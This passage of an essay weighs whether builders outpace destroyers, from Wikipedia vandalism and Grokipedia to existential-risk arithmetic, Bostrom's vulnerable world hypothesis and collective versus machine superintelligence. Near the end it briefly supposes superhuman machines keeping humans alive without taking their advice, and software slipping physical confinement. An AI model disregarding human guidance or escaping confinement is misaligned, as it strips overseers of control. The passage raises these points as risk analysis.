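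Language models might even help with disagreements. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had small groups of people in Britain write down their views on political questions. A language model drafted a statement for the whole group, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

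That advantage is modest, and Wikipedia disputes are a different kind of problem because everyone can accept a sentence about a massacre that may still misrepresent the sources. Song and colleagues also cite research in which models applied Wikipedia's neutrality policy differently from its editors. English Wikipedia bans machine-written comments in its discussions, so a trial there would need an exception.

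### An encyclopedia without volunteers

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's chatbot writes, avoids the problem of unreviewed submissions because the public can't edit it directly. Readers may suggest corrections, which the chatbot accepts or rejects. Checking text then takes as little human work as writing it, but the same program does both. If it relies on an unreliable source, it can repeat the mistake in thousands of articles, and no editor who disagrees can remove it.

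The independent studies of Grokipedia's first version suggest that this happened. *What did Elon change?* found that more than half of the Grokipedia articles it collected came from Wikipedia. It also found that Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including dozens of citations to Infowars, a conspiracy site, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. Ratings by outside scholars gave a similar result, so the finding does not rest only on the judgment of Wikipedia's editors, whom Musk's supporters would call biased. The two encyclopedias differed most on elected officials and controversial subjects.

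The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025* described Grokipedia's early reviews as "absolutely brutal", yet considered Grokipedia the most credible challenge to Wikipedia since Wikipedia overtook *Britannica*. Both judgements can be right, because the studies describe what a model from autumn 2025 could do, and Musk can afford to keep improving Grokipedia. A fair test of a newer version would be to look up a sample of footnotes from both encyclopedias, as Wiki Education's staff did, and check whether the sources contain the claims.

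## Does Wikipedia's survival show that builders beat destroyers?

Vinge had changed his mind by 2012, when he was citing Wikipedia as one reason to think that the Makers had a chance against the Breakers, including Breakers with weapons. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one website, which may be unusual because it is the project people remember. Vandalism on Wikipedia also differs from a bombing in that editors can undo almost all of it.

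### Did the other projects die of malice or neglect?

Benjamin Mako Hill, a researcher at MIT, compared Wikipedia with seven other early attempts at a collaborative online encyclopedia. When he announced his talk on them, *Almost Wikipedia* (2011), he guessed that his audience had heard only of Wikipedia. Nieman Lab's report of the talk, *The contribution conundrum* (2011), lists the others. Interpedia lasted from late 1993 to mid-1994, and the Distributed Encyclopedia from 1997 to 1998. Everything2 and h2g2 were still running in 2011. Nupedia and the Info Network both closed in 2003, and GNUpedia merged with Nupedia.

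For the finished study, Hill (2013) drew on eleven interviews and about 3,000 pages of archives. He found that several of the seven other projects had built lasting communities, though none came close to Wikipedia's size. In his view, Wikipedia attracted more people because they already knew what an encyclopedia was, because contributing took little effort, and because nobody seemed to own the articles. Other founders wanted to find out what an online reference work could be, which left contributors unsure what to write. Wikipedia was also the only project of the eight that did not build its own software. GNUpedia had several people working on its infrastructure and none on its articles. One founder told Hill that the community was supposed to write the content, but that no community existed.

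These are all reasons why people did not join. Nupedia is the clearest case, because an article had to pass seven stages of review before publication. That process would have stopped almost any vandal, but Nupedia produced only 21 articles in its first year. Neglect is common outside encyclopedias too. Hill wrote in his doctoral dissertation that the vast majority of attempts at this kind of collaboration "never even attract a second contributor".

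The study can't settle how much each cause mattered, because it has only one great success to explain and relies heavily on founders' memories. Luck may also have played a part. In *Wikipedia's heritage*, Reagle asked why digital encyclopedias took more than fifty years to arrive after people first imagined them. His answer included "happenstance" along with a clear goal and workable technology.

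Malice can also matter a lot even if it causes few of the failures. Vandals have little reason to bother with a site that nobody reads, so most projects die before anyone attacks them. Suppose that 1,000 projects start, 950 never find contributors, and vandals wreck 25 of the 50 that do. Vandals then cause fewer than 3 percent of the failures but destroy half of the projects that attract contributors. These numbers are made up, and nobody seems to know the real ones. Judging whether Makers beat Breakers requires knowing what share of growing projects vandals destroy, and Hill's sample is much too small to estimate that.

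The *Los Angeles Times* ran one project that did attract both contributors and vandals. In June 2005 it put an editorial about the Iraq war on a wiki and invited readers to rewrite it. The page opened on a Friday and nearly 1,000 people registered, according to the newspaper's report, *‘Wikitorial’ Pulled Due to Vandalism*. Jimmy Wales volunteered to oversee part of the discussion and soon suggested splitting the editorial into two, one against the war and one for staying in Iraq. Around midnight on Saturday, the editor who had proposed the experiment stopped monitoring it for the night. Vandals then began flooding the page with pornographic images. At about four in the morning, someone phoned Rob Barrett, who managed the website, and he shut the page down.

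The Los Angeles Times closed its "Wikitorial" because of vandalism, but it had left the site almost undefended. In a radio interview summarised in *LA Times Learns about Wiki Vandalism* (2005), Wales said that policing a wiki is very difficult without a giant community of guardians. Kathy Gill, in an analysis summarised by Downes in *Where Now for Collaborative Journalism?* (2005), pointed out that the newspaper had no such community and did not try to create one. It had also picked one of the most divisive subjects available. The Irish Times' *Why a noble idea descended into pornography* blamed the terms of the invitation, because the Los Angeles Times wanted readers to do its editors' work without pay.

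The technology writer Dan Gillmor argued at the time that good users would eventually have made the vandalism pointless. He may have been right, but the experiment lasted less than two days. Barrett said he might try again if there were "no risk of vandalism", but Wikipedia has never been free of that risk. A newspaper may have good reason to be stricter, since an obscene picture under its name is embarrassing even if someone removes it within a minute.

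In another part of his dissertation, Hill examined the internal records of many wikis and found that they became less democratic and more oligarchic as they mobilised volunteers (MIT Media Lab, *Benjamin Mako Hill Thesis Defense*, 2013). A project with many Makers may therefore still depend on a few of them, which makes it easier to capture.

### Harm that nobody can revert

The earlier model of Makers and Breakers subtracts the work that Breakers destroy from the work that Makers add, so enough Makers always win. This is reasonable for articles but makes no sense for a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to offset the damage.

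Many harms that humanity could recover from are still irreversible for some people. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom reserved the term "existential" for outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, but he noted that such events could still be terminal for individuals and persecuted groups. Wikipedia's editors deal with much milder harm than either kind.

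Suppose that 1,000 people or groups each have a 0.01 percent chance, every year, of causing irreversible harm to everyone. Each then has a 0.9999 chance of not causing it that year. The chance that none of them causes it is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.905, so the yearly risk is about 9.5 percent. Over 20 years, the chance of escaping harm is 0.9999 to the power of 20,000, or about 0.135, so the risk is about 86 percent.

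| Dangerous actors | Yearly chance for each | Risk in one year | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 2% |

This calculation does not include the number of benign people. Eight billion Makers are therefore no safer than eight thousand unless they change one of the numbers it does include, for instance by dissuading a would-be attacker or catching him before he acts.

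The calculation assumes that the actors are independent and that their number and chances stay constant. If they all acted in the same year or not at all, the yearly risk would be 0.01 percent, and the risk over 20 years about 0.2 percent. Real attackers fall somewhere in between, because they imitate one another and face the same obstacles. Societies also tend to become more careful after a near miss. The figure of 0.01 percent is invented, and nobody knows whether even one actor has such a chance today. The example does show how reliable prevention would have to be. Keeping the 20-year risk to 1 percent would mean reducing each actor's yearly chance to about one in two million.

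Wikipedia falls far short of this. Its editors dealt with some 2.1 million incidents of damage in about four years, mostly by repairing the damage afterwards. If that damage had been irreversible, even a filter that stopped 99.99 percent of the incidents would have left 210 that no one could repair.

A long record of small recoveries can also mislead us about large disasters. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, noted that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which frequency falls quite slowly as severity rises. If wars that are ten times as deadly happen half as often, each tenfold step contributes five times as many expected deaths as the last. Hanson concluded that most of the expected harm from wars and earthquakes lies in events that kill most people on Earth, which extends the pattern far beyond the historical record.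 It is hard to see how an earthquake could kill that many people, so the pattern must break down at some level of severity, but nobody knows what that level is for wars.

### Vinge's continuing fears

Vinge worried about catastrophe both before and after he became hopeful about Wikipedia. Replying to critics in about 1998, he remarked that if intelligent species tend to destroy themselves, this would explain the lack of any sign of aliens better than the singularity does. He also described two states racing to build a superhuman mind, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good, and taking very big risks in the last few hours. He thought such a race might cause extinction.

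In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he said that people happily ignore a catastrophic risk they can't quantify if the behaviour that causes it keeps bringing greater rewards. His example was society's growing dependence on computers embedded in everything. He trusted the variety of software to prevent a complete failure, but was less sure about so many systems depending on the same semiconductor parts.

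In 2007, a year after he dedicated a novel to Wikipedia, Vinge told Reason that nuclear war between states was the most likely threat to humanity's existence. His main concern was mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters the other by promising to destroy it in return. He said that between 1970 and 1990, states might have used tens of thousands of warheads within days, "perhaps without any conscious political trigger". If states did not destroy everyone first, he expected terrorism to become an existential threat eventually, once technology let "anyone having a bad hair day" devastate a continent.

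Nuclear war does not fit well into the picture of Makers and Breakers, because the people who design and guard the weapons are mostly skilled professionals who believe they are protecting their country. In his notes for the Long Now Foundation talk that February, Vinge wrote that he could think of no other threat in which "our genius is so explicitly aimed at our own destruction". The danger remains even if good-hearted people outnumber destructive ones, because some of the good-hearted people help to run the system.

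In the same notes, Vinge asked how soon technology might give "irritable individuals the power to kill us all", but did not claim to know. He compared humanity's position with medicine. Researchers in the Framingham study learned which habits are dangerous by following many people's health for decades, but humanity has only one history to study. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth, which would increase the number of histories and might survive if Earth did not. Such a settlement would be civilisation's closest equivalent to a saved copy of a Wikipedia page. Vinge admitted that the ability to launch things cheaply enough to build one would come "very close to having a WMD capability", so creating this backup might itself be dangerous.

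Vinge thought in 2010 that once most objects are networked, an attack on software could become an attack on a building or an aeroplane, blurring the line between editing a text and doing physical damage. He also saw a milder side to this, since an aeroplane that can't take off because of its software is much better than one that crashes.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom developed the fear of irritable individuals into a general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

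He asked readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A bomb actually needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very difficult to make. That difficulty was a matter of luck, and physicists did not know about it before they had done the research.

The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing terrible things, and no authority can reliably restrain states. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15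 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so a black ball need not be existential in his earlier sense.

Some of the vulnerabilities he described don't involve malicious people, so stopping every Breaker wouldn't remove them. For example, two states might each have a strong reason to attack first, or billions of people might each do a small amount of damage that adds up to a disaster.

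Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A sceptic can reply that we don't know how many black balls are in the urn, or whether there are any. Civilisation's survival so far does little to settle the question, since only survivors are around to check. The forgotten encyclopedias raised the same problem, but people could still interview the founders of those that failed, which would be impossible after a civilisation was destroyed.

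A better objection is that people who want mass destruction are rarely competent enough to cause it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained chemists, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people. This is good evidence about the technology of 1995, but it is less reassuring about the case Bostrom had in mind, a future weapon that needs no chemists.

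Bostrom's remedies have attracted the most criticism. They include much stronger global governance and preventive policing, which in its extreme form would mean watching everyone all the time. A government with such powers might prevent a disaster, but Bostrom acknowledged that whoever captured it could make a tyranny permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe by his own definition. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if his remedies are not worth the risk.

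### Does defence improve as both sides spend more?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study the security effects of new technology, gave a reason to doubt that attackers must always gain. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), they argued that in some kinds of conflict, including ground invasions and attacks on flawed software, growing investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender. The attacker can find a gap when defenders are few, but once there are enough defenders to cover every gap, adding equally to both sides helps the defence.

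A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *q*. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. A flaw is usable only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). The chance that at least one of the ten is usable is 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))¹⁰. If both sides search so little that *q* is 1 percent, this is about 9 percent. It rises to 94 percent when *q* is 50 percent and falls back to about 9 percent when *q* is 99 percent.

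This is encouraging for the Makers, because they could win without there being fewer Breakers. But it works only if there are a limited number of weak points and the defenders can fix them. Programmers keep adding flaws as they add features, and owners are often slow to install repairs. People also can't rewrite the human immune system as they can a program. Defenders still have to get through the 94 percent years to reach the safer ones, and if the harm from one successful attack is irreversible, even 9 percent is far too high.

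### The best case for many watchers

In *The Disaster Stack*, Vinge (2012) wrote that "the Breakers may yet win", but he extended his hope for a broad populism to disasters. He thought billions of connected Makers might outmatch the destructive power of accidents and small groups. In the worked example, this would mean reducing each actor's chance of success.

Open-source software offers some evidence that this can happen. The programmer Eric Raymond summed up the hope as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Someone who finds a flaw can publish a repair, and everyone who uses the program can install it. But this depends on people examining the code. In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which much of the web used for encryption. The flaw had been in public code, where anyone could have read it, for about two years. Luck played a large part in the later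 discovery of the XZ Utils backdoor.

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Li and colleagues, 2014) estimated that 24 to 55 percent of popular secure websites were initially vulnerable to the Heartbleed flaw. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before it was announced, but attacks began within about a day of the announcement. Announcing a repair therefore also alerts attackers to the flaw. The researchers notified the operators of some vulnerable computers, which increased repairs by nearly half, so shared vigilance did help. But a repair could not recover any passwords already stolen.

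Evidence from terrorism also supports Vinge's belief in ordinary vigilance. *Building on Clues* (Strom et al., 2010) examined 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, of which the authorities foiled 68. More than 80 percent of the foiled plots came to light through observations by police or the public. If watchers stopped four in five of the attempts in the worked example, the 20-year risk of irreversible harm would fall from 86 percent to about a third, which would still be appalling. The real risk might be higher, because the plots that people notice are likely to be the clumsier ones.

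Repair is slower when the damage is biological. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna had designed a vaccine within days. Testing and manufacture took until December, by which time the virus had killed about 1.5 million people according to official counts. Sharing information openly saved a lot of time, but a vaccine can't be delivered to people overnight like a software update.

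Vinge's essay is mostly about limiting harm after prevention has failed. His "stack" has three layers. The lowest is a communication network that would keep working in an emergency, with phones drawing power from car batteries if necessary. Above it is a store of plans and programs for every disaster that hobbyists can imagine, which he thought would at first be only a little more ambitious than Wikipedia. The top layer is the people on the spot. After a train crash, they would use their phones' sensors and their own observations to work out whether the cause was an earthquake, a bomb or a gas leak. They would then look up the right plan and locate medical equipment and anyone nearby with medical training. If this worked, people might be able to endure some disasters that they otherwise could not.

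He took part of the idea from the writer David Brin, who had pointed to the passengers of United Flight 93 on 11 September 2001. They learned by telephone what had happened to other hijacked planes and fought back, although until that morning the recommended response to a hijacking had been very different. They could adapt so quickly only because other attacks had come first and other people were alive to tell them, whereas a large enough first attack would leave nobody to learn from it.

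Vinge noticed that planning for disasters often looks like research by people who want to cause them, and he worried that governments would suppress the hobbyists who do it. He said less about the risk that Breakers would read the plans. A public catalogue of ways to cripple a city helps both sides, and Breakers need only one entry that Makers have not yet dealt with.

People at the conference session where Vinge presented the idea also objected that everything depends on survivors cooperating. He had some evidence that they do. Stewart Brand, who had been through the 1989 earthquake in northern California and later wrote about the rescues, told him that civilians had arrived before the professionals and had done a lot of good. Most had little idea what they were doing, and some got in the way, but the police let them carry on. Vinge also noted that it helped a lot that the volunteers had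 fire boats and hoses. A regional earthquake leaves that equipment, and the institutions behind it, mostly intact.

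## Could networked humanity become a superintelligence, and would that be safer?

Vinge's plan for disasters needs billions of people to work together far better than any group has managed. Successful open projects mostly do one kind of work, such as compiling an encyclopedia, whereas a superintelligence would have to surpass people at nearly everything. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out fairly precisely what a group would have to achieve to count as one.

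### Three ways to be superhuman

Bostrom distinguished speed, quality and collective superintelligence. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* gives his definition of a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. One of his examples, which organism.earth quotes, is a software copy of a brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as the original and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, five years of work would take a little over four hours.

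The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the book, explains the idea by comparing people with other animals. For example, a dog whose brain ran ten thousand times faster would still not learn algebra.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to the EA Forum, Bostrom requires performance that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. This is much harder than outperforming one person, because companies, universities and the whole of science are current cognitive systems. Bostrom tied the threshold to the early twenty-first century, and remarked that present-day humanity might come close to being a collective superintelligence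 by Ice Age standards.

The economist Glen Weyl uses the word more broadly. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he says that superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can do things that people can't do on their own. Weyl and Bostrom don't disagree much about the facts, but Weyl is comparing a corporation with one person, while Bostrom's definition requires something far more capable than today's corporations. Networked humanity became superintelligent long before the internet by Weyl's definition, so the interesting question is whether it could meet Bostrom's.

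Bostrom also thought that the three forms of superintelligence could eventually lead to one another. A group with no exceptional thinkers might still design a machine that thinks exceptionally well, so networked humanity could help create a superintelligence even if it never became one itself.

### An internet that wakes up

Bostrom's book has less than two pages on networks and organisations. *SRG 4*, another set of notes from the same reading group, lists the improvements he had in mind: better communication, incentives that make members want what the group wants, fewer bureaucratic failures, and better ways of combining what people know. He counted the internet as one network that might become superintelligent in this way.

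Bostrom also considered the idea that the internet might "wake up" and become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He objected that engineers have found machine intelligence very hard to build on purpose, so it is hard to believe that it would appear by accident. He thought it more plausible that people might improve search engines, data formats and software agents over many years until the network lacked only one ingredient, and that adding it would set off a rapid growth in intelligence. He called this "at least conceivable", but observed that it is a version of the AI path to superintelligence.

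In that version, human users have little to do once the last ingredient is in place, and the network doesn't need to be aware.

### Why Vinge and Heylighen were hopeful

Vinge wrote in his 2010 notes on the singularity that the path through networks, like the path through intelligence amplification, "gives hope that something like humanity can provide guidance to further progress". He thought people had an advantage because they were here first. Despite their biological limits, they could keep up with the early stages and perhaps influence them. He also paraphrased the writer David Brin's picture of a joint mind, in which computers add processing power and humans supply the desires and goals.

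Vinge also had an argument for people who worry about what happens later. He wrote that disasters can happen to any kind of being and that humans are "the all-purpose backup", so even superhuman machines should be glad to have some around. This gives machines a reason to keep people alive, but not to take their advice.

Heylighen's hope rests on his proposal that links between web pages could strengthen when people follow them, much as connections between neurons in a brain strengthen when the neurons are active together. In the mid-1990s he and Johan Bollen tried this on a web of 150 common English nouns. Visitors moved from each word to whichever listed word seemed most closely related, and the software promoted the links they used. The web's links gradually came to resemble the associations people make between words, although nobody had designed them to.

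Heylighen took this idea much further in his 2015 essay *Return to Eden?*. He argued that superhuman intelligence would be spread across all people and their machines rather than contained in one AI system. He expected this global brain to acquire practical versions of the divine attributes within a few decades. It would know whatever people need to know, be available everywhere, provide any product efficiently, and aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number.

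The experiment gives some support to the claim about knowledge, since the web of nouns stored something that no single visitor had put there. It doesn't support the claim about benevolence, because links that strengthen with use will do so whether that use is good or harmful. Social media feeds that show people more of what they react to work on a similar principle.

### Does adding people add intelligence?

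AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several ways in which groups can outdo individuals. They can do more of the same work at once; ten therapists, for example, can see ten times as many patients as one. Members can also specialise, teach one another, and notice one another's mistakes. The page also collects some old experiments, with mixed results. A 1938 study found that groups beat individuals at solving crossword puzzles but not at making them. In a 1952 study of twenty questions, groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

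Making a crossword is hard to split among people because each word limits the words that cross it. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that corporations can do far more than any person when a job splits into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone, but that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity "would probably fail where Einstein succeeded".

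Nobody can run that experiment, but the result would depend on each physicist's chance of finding the theory. If each had an independent one in a thousand chance, the chance that at least one of ten thousand would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99 percent. If each had no chance, ten thousand working separately would fail too. A crowd is a good way to find rare ability, as Foldit's was, but it can't find an ability that none of its members has. Its members might still develop that ability together if some supplied the mathematics and others the physical insight, as has often happened in the history of science.

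Bostrom imagined a planet called MegaEarth, with the same technology as ours but a million times as many people. If one person in 10 billion has the talent of an Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once. He thought such a civilisation would count as a collective superintelligence.

One reader objected in the comments on *Superintelligence 5* that history doesn't fit this pattern. Athens had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals and still produced Aristotle, while the modern world has vastly more trained composers than eighteenth-century Vienna but not a thousand Mozarts. He said he had compared four lists of important advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand or more between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists rose. He blamed the way science is organised, because scientists can read only a tiny part of what others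 write.

Other readers thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that each experiment he published had to be much harder than the last. Another weakness is that people who compile lists of great advances may pick a similar number for each generation, however much has happened. And if the number of scientists made no difference, science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down, which is very hard to believe.

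Better data suggest that adding researchers brings strongly diminishing returns. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The extra researchers were still useful, because progress would have slowed without them.

In any case, MegaEarth is not a realistic option. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would grow by about a quarter, from about 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Most of the improvement on the human side would have to come from connecting existing people and freeing more of their time.

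Connecting people also takes time. If each member of a team works 40 hours a week and spends six minutes of it keeping up with each colleague, a team of *N* people has *N*(40 − 0.1(*N* − 1)) hours a week left for other work. Ten people have 391 hours between them, and a hundred have 3,010. The total peaks at about 4,020 hours with 200 people and falls to 40 hours with 400.

Large organisations avoid this by making sure most members never need to talk to one another. Hierarchies do this with managers, and wikis do it with the page itself, since an editor only has to read the current article to see what needs doing. Heylighen calls the wiki's method stigmergy, a term from the study of termites, which coordinate their building by responding to the state of the nest. Stigmergy is probably the main reason open projects can grow so large, but it works best when people can quickly see the current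 state of the work.

### A limit on the wisdom of crowds

The limit of one kind of group performance can be calculated exactly. Suppose *N* people estimate the same quantity, such as the weight of an ox, and the group's answer is their average. Each estimate has variance *s*², which measures how widely it tends to scatter around the truth, and any two people's errors have correlation *r*.

The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *N*². There are *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*², so the result is

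*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

The second term shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but the first stays where it is. Take *s* = 10 kilograms and *r* = 0.2. The standard deviation of the average, which is the square root of its variance, goes down as follows:

| People | Standard deviation if *r* = 0.2 | Standard deviation if *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.29 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 4.56 | 1 |
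| 10,000 | 4.47 | 0.1 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the average can never fall below 4.47. Everyone on Earth would do only as well as five people whose errors were unrelated, because five independent estimates also give a variance of 20. People's errors are correlated when they have read the same newspaper, or when they have all forgotten that the ox is wet. Reducing the correlation to 0.05 would lower the minimum to 2.24, while adding people would not lower it at all. The formula also assumes that the estimates are right on average. If everyone tends to guess ten kilograms too high, averaging does not reduce that error.

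This is a serious limit on polls, markets and forecasting sites, but it doesn't apply to a group that divides its work. It applies only when everybody answers the same question and the group averages the answers. Wikipedia's editors don't average their corrections, and the hundredth is worth as much as the first. The lost dog's owner didn't average the places where neighbours had seen it either, since that would have sent her to a spot where nobody had seen the dog.

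### Are some groups generally intelligent?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and three colleagues reported in *Science* that groups have a similar general factor. They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, varied tasks, including brainstorming, visual puzzles and dividing up limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor explained 43 percent of the variation in performance.

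The factor was only weakly related to members' average or highest intelligence score, as *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review of the field, also notes. It was more strongly related to how well members read emotions from photographs of people's eyes and how evenly they shared the conversation. Groups with more women did better, apparently because women scored higher on the emotion-reading test.

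The 43 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds. With five tasks, the largest factor must explain at least 20 percent of the variation even when the tasks have nothing in common, and chance will push that share higher in a small sample.

Critics proposed other explanations. *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012) reports Woodley and Bell's suggestion that the factor might largely reflect members' personalities. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined data from the original studies and some later ones. They found weak support for a general factor, and showed by simulation that a few groups who weren't trying could make one appear to exist. That year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta published three new experiments with 312 people. They found a general factor, but members' own IQs accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking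 nor the number of women helped.

Christoph Riedl, Woolley and three colleagues replied in 2021 with a much larger analysis, pooling 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) describes this second conclusion as the consensus. That seems too strong while Bates and Gupta's result stands, particularly since Woolley and Thomas Malone co-wrote both the original study and the large analysis. The existence of some general factor is now fairly well supported, but researchers still disagree about what causes it.

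Even if Woolley and her colleagues are right, we can infer little about superintelligence from their collective intelligence factor. It describes differences in performance among small groups, and a group can have a high score without beating its best member. Nobody has shown that the same factor exists in groups of a million.

### Would a smarter humanity be safer?

Yang and Sandberg argue that better collective intelligence would make people safer from many catastrophes at once. They compare it to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps against both a gust of wind and a wobble in the rope. Pandemics, nuclear crises and AI accidents have different causes, but the outcome of each depends on whether governments, scientists and the public can pool what they know and act on it.

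Yang and Sandberg give some good examples. In 2009 DARPA, which later ran the contest with shredded documents, hid ten red weather balloons across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from MIT did it in under nine hours. It promised $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. This gave everyone a reason to spread the word, and because the payments added up to less than $4,000 a balloon however long the chain was, the team could never owe more than the prize. Yang and Sandberg suggest that similar methods could locate infected people or dangerous objects. They also cite a prediction market that forecast disease rates more accurately than extrapolation from past trends.

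Most research on groups concerns routine tasks, so Yang and Sandberg say someone should check whether the findings hold in emergencies. They also admit that institutions tend to form after a disaster, which may be too late for the worst disasters, and that central control may be better when people must avoid a catastrophe at all costs.

They are less convincing about conflict. They argue that differences between people can be a resource, because fish in a shoal want to go in different directions and yet the shoal as a whole responds sensibly to its surroundings. This holds for differences in information, but the fish all share the goal of not being eaten. Two countries that want the same island have conflicting goals, and sharing data about the island will not resolve their dispute.

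A more basic worry is that a capable group can do terrible things. Bostrom noted that his definition of collective intelligence does not imply that a society with more of it is better off, or even wiser. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was one of the most effective collaborations in history. A commenter on *SRG 4* made the same point about using genetics to raise individual intelligence, saying that "smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas".

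Whether better collaboration helps or hurts on balance depends on what it speeds up. Suppose a dangerous technology is 20 years away and an adequate safeguard against it is 25 years away, leaving people exposed for five years.

| What happens twice as fast | Danger arrives | Safeguard arrives | Years of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 20 | Year 25 | 5 |
| Both | Year 10 | Year 12.5 | 2.5 |
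| Only the danger | Year 10 | Year 25 | 15 |
| Only the safeguard | Year 20 | Year 12.5 | 0 |

If collective intelligence improves everything equally, it halves the period of exposure, which supports Yang and Sandberg's argument. But the internet has probably helped research more than diplomacy, since scientists can share a result in an afternoon while ratifying a treaty still takes years. Some safeguards also can't be sped up, such as testing a drug's effects over ten years. Bostrom distinguished risks that build up for as long as people remain in a dangerous state from risks that come with a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligent machine. A shorter wait doesn't reduce the second kind of risk unless people use the time better.

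Bostrom thought it was clearly best to improve education and collective decision-making before pursuing dangerous inventions. In a passage reproduced in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), he wrote that a politically united world could do this, putting off those inventions until it had thoroughly reviewed its options, but that humanity is currently neither united nor wise in the relevant sense.

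There are still decent reasons to prefer this path to one that goes through AI. A group of people depends on its members' cooperation, and they can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, so it would struggle to pursue a goal that nearly all of them found monstrous. Groups are also slow, which gives other people time to object. *Superintelligence 5* remarks that a company can take months to think about something an employee would notice in a minute. AI Impacts points out that physical barriers such as fences can confine people but would be less reliable against software. Weyl adds that digital systems become dangerous when people separate them from human feedback.

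These protections are limited. Having human members protects a group fairly well against goals that no human would share, but much less against hatred, rivalry and the wish to finish what one has started, which people readily share. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not going to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. Hardly anyone followed him, and the work continued.

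### How the paths stand in 2026

When the reading group discussed organisations in 2014, one commenter on *SRG 4* said that a team of people with better and better AI tools would have no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Events since then support the second commenter's view. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in a contest whose problems are hard to split into parts. AI has advanced much further since, while the methods people use to collaborate have changed much less.

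Brundage's *Superintelligence review* reports that Bostrom considered the advantages of AI over biological minds "enormous", partly because people can copy and edit software and give it more memory and processing power. A company can run a thousand copies of a good program tomorrow, but a person takes about twenty years to become a good programmer. Machines can therefore form collectives too, and these aren't limited to 10 billion members.

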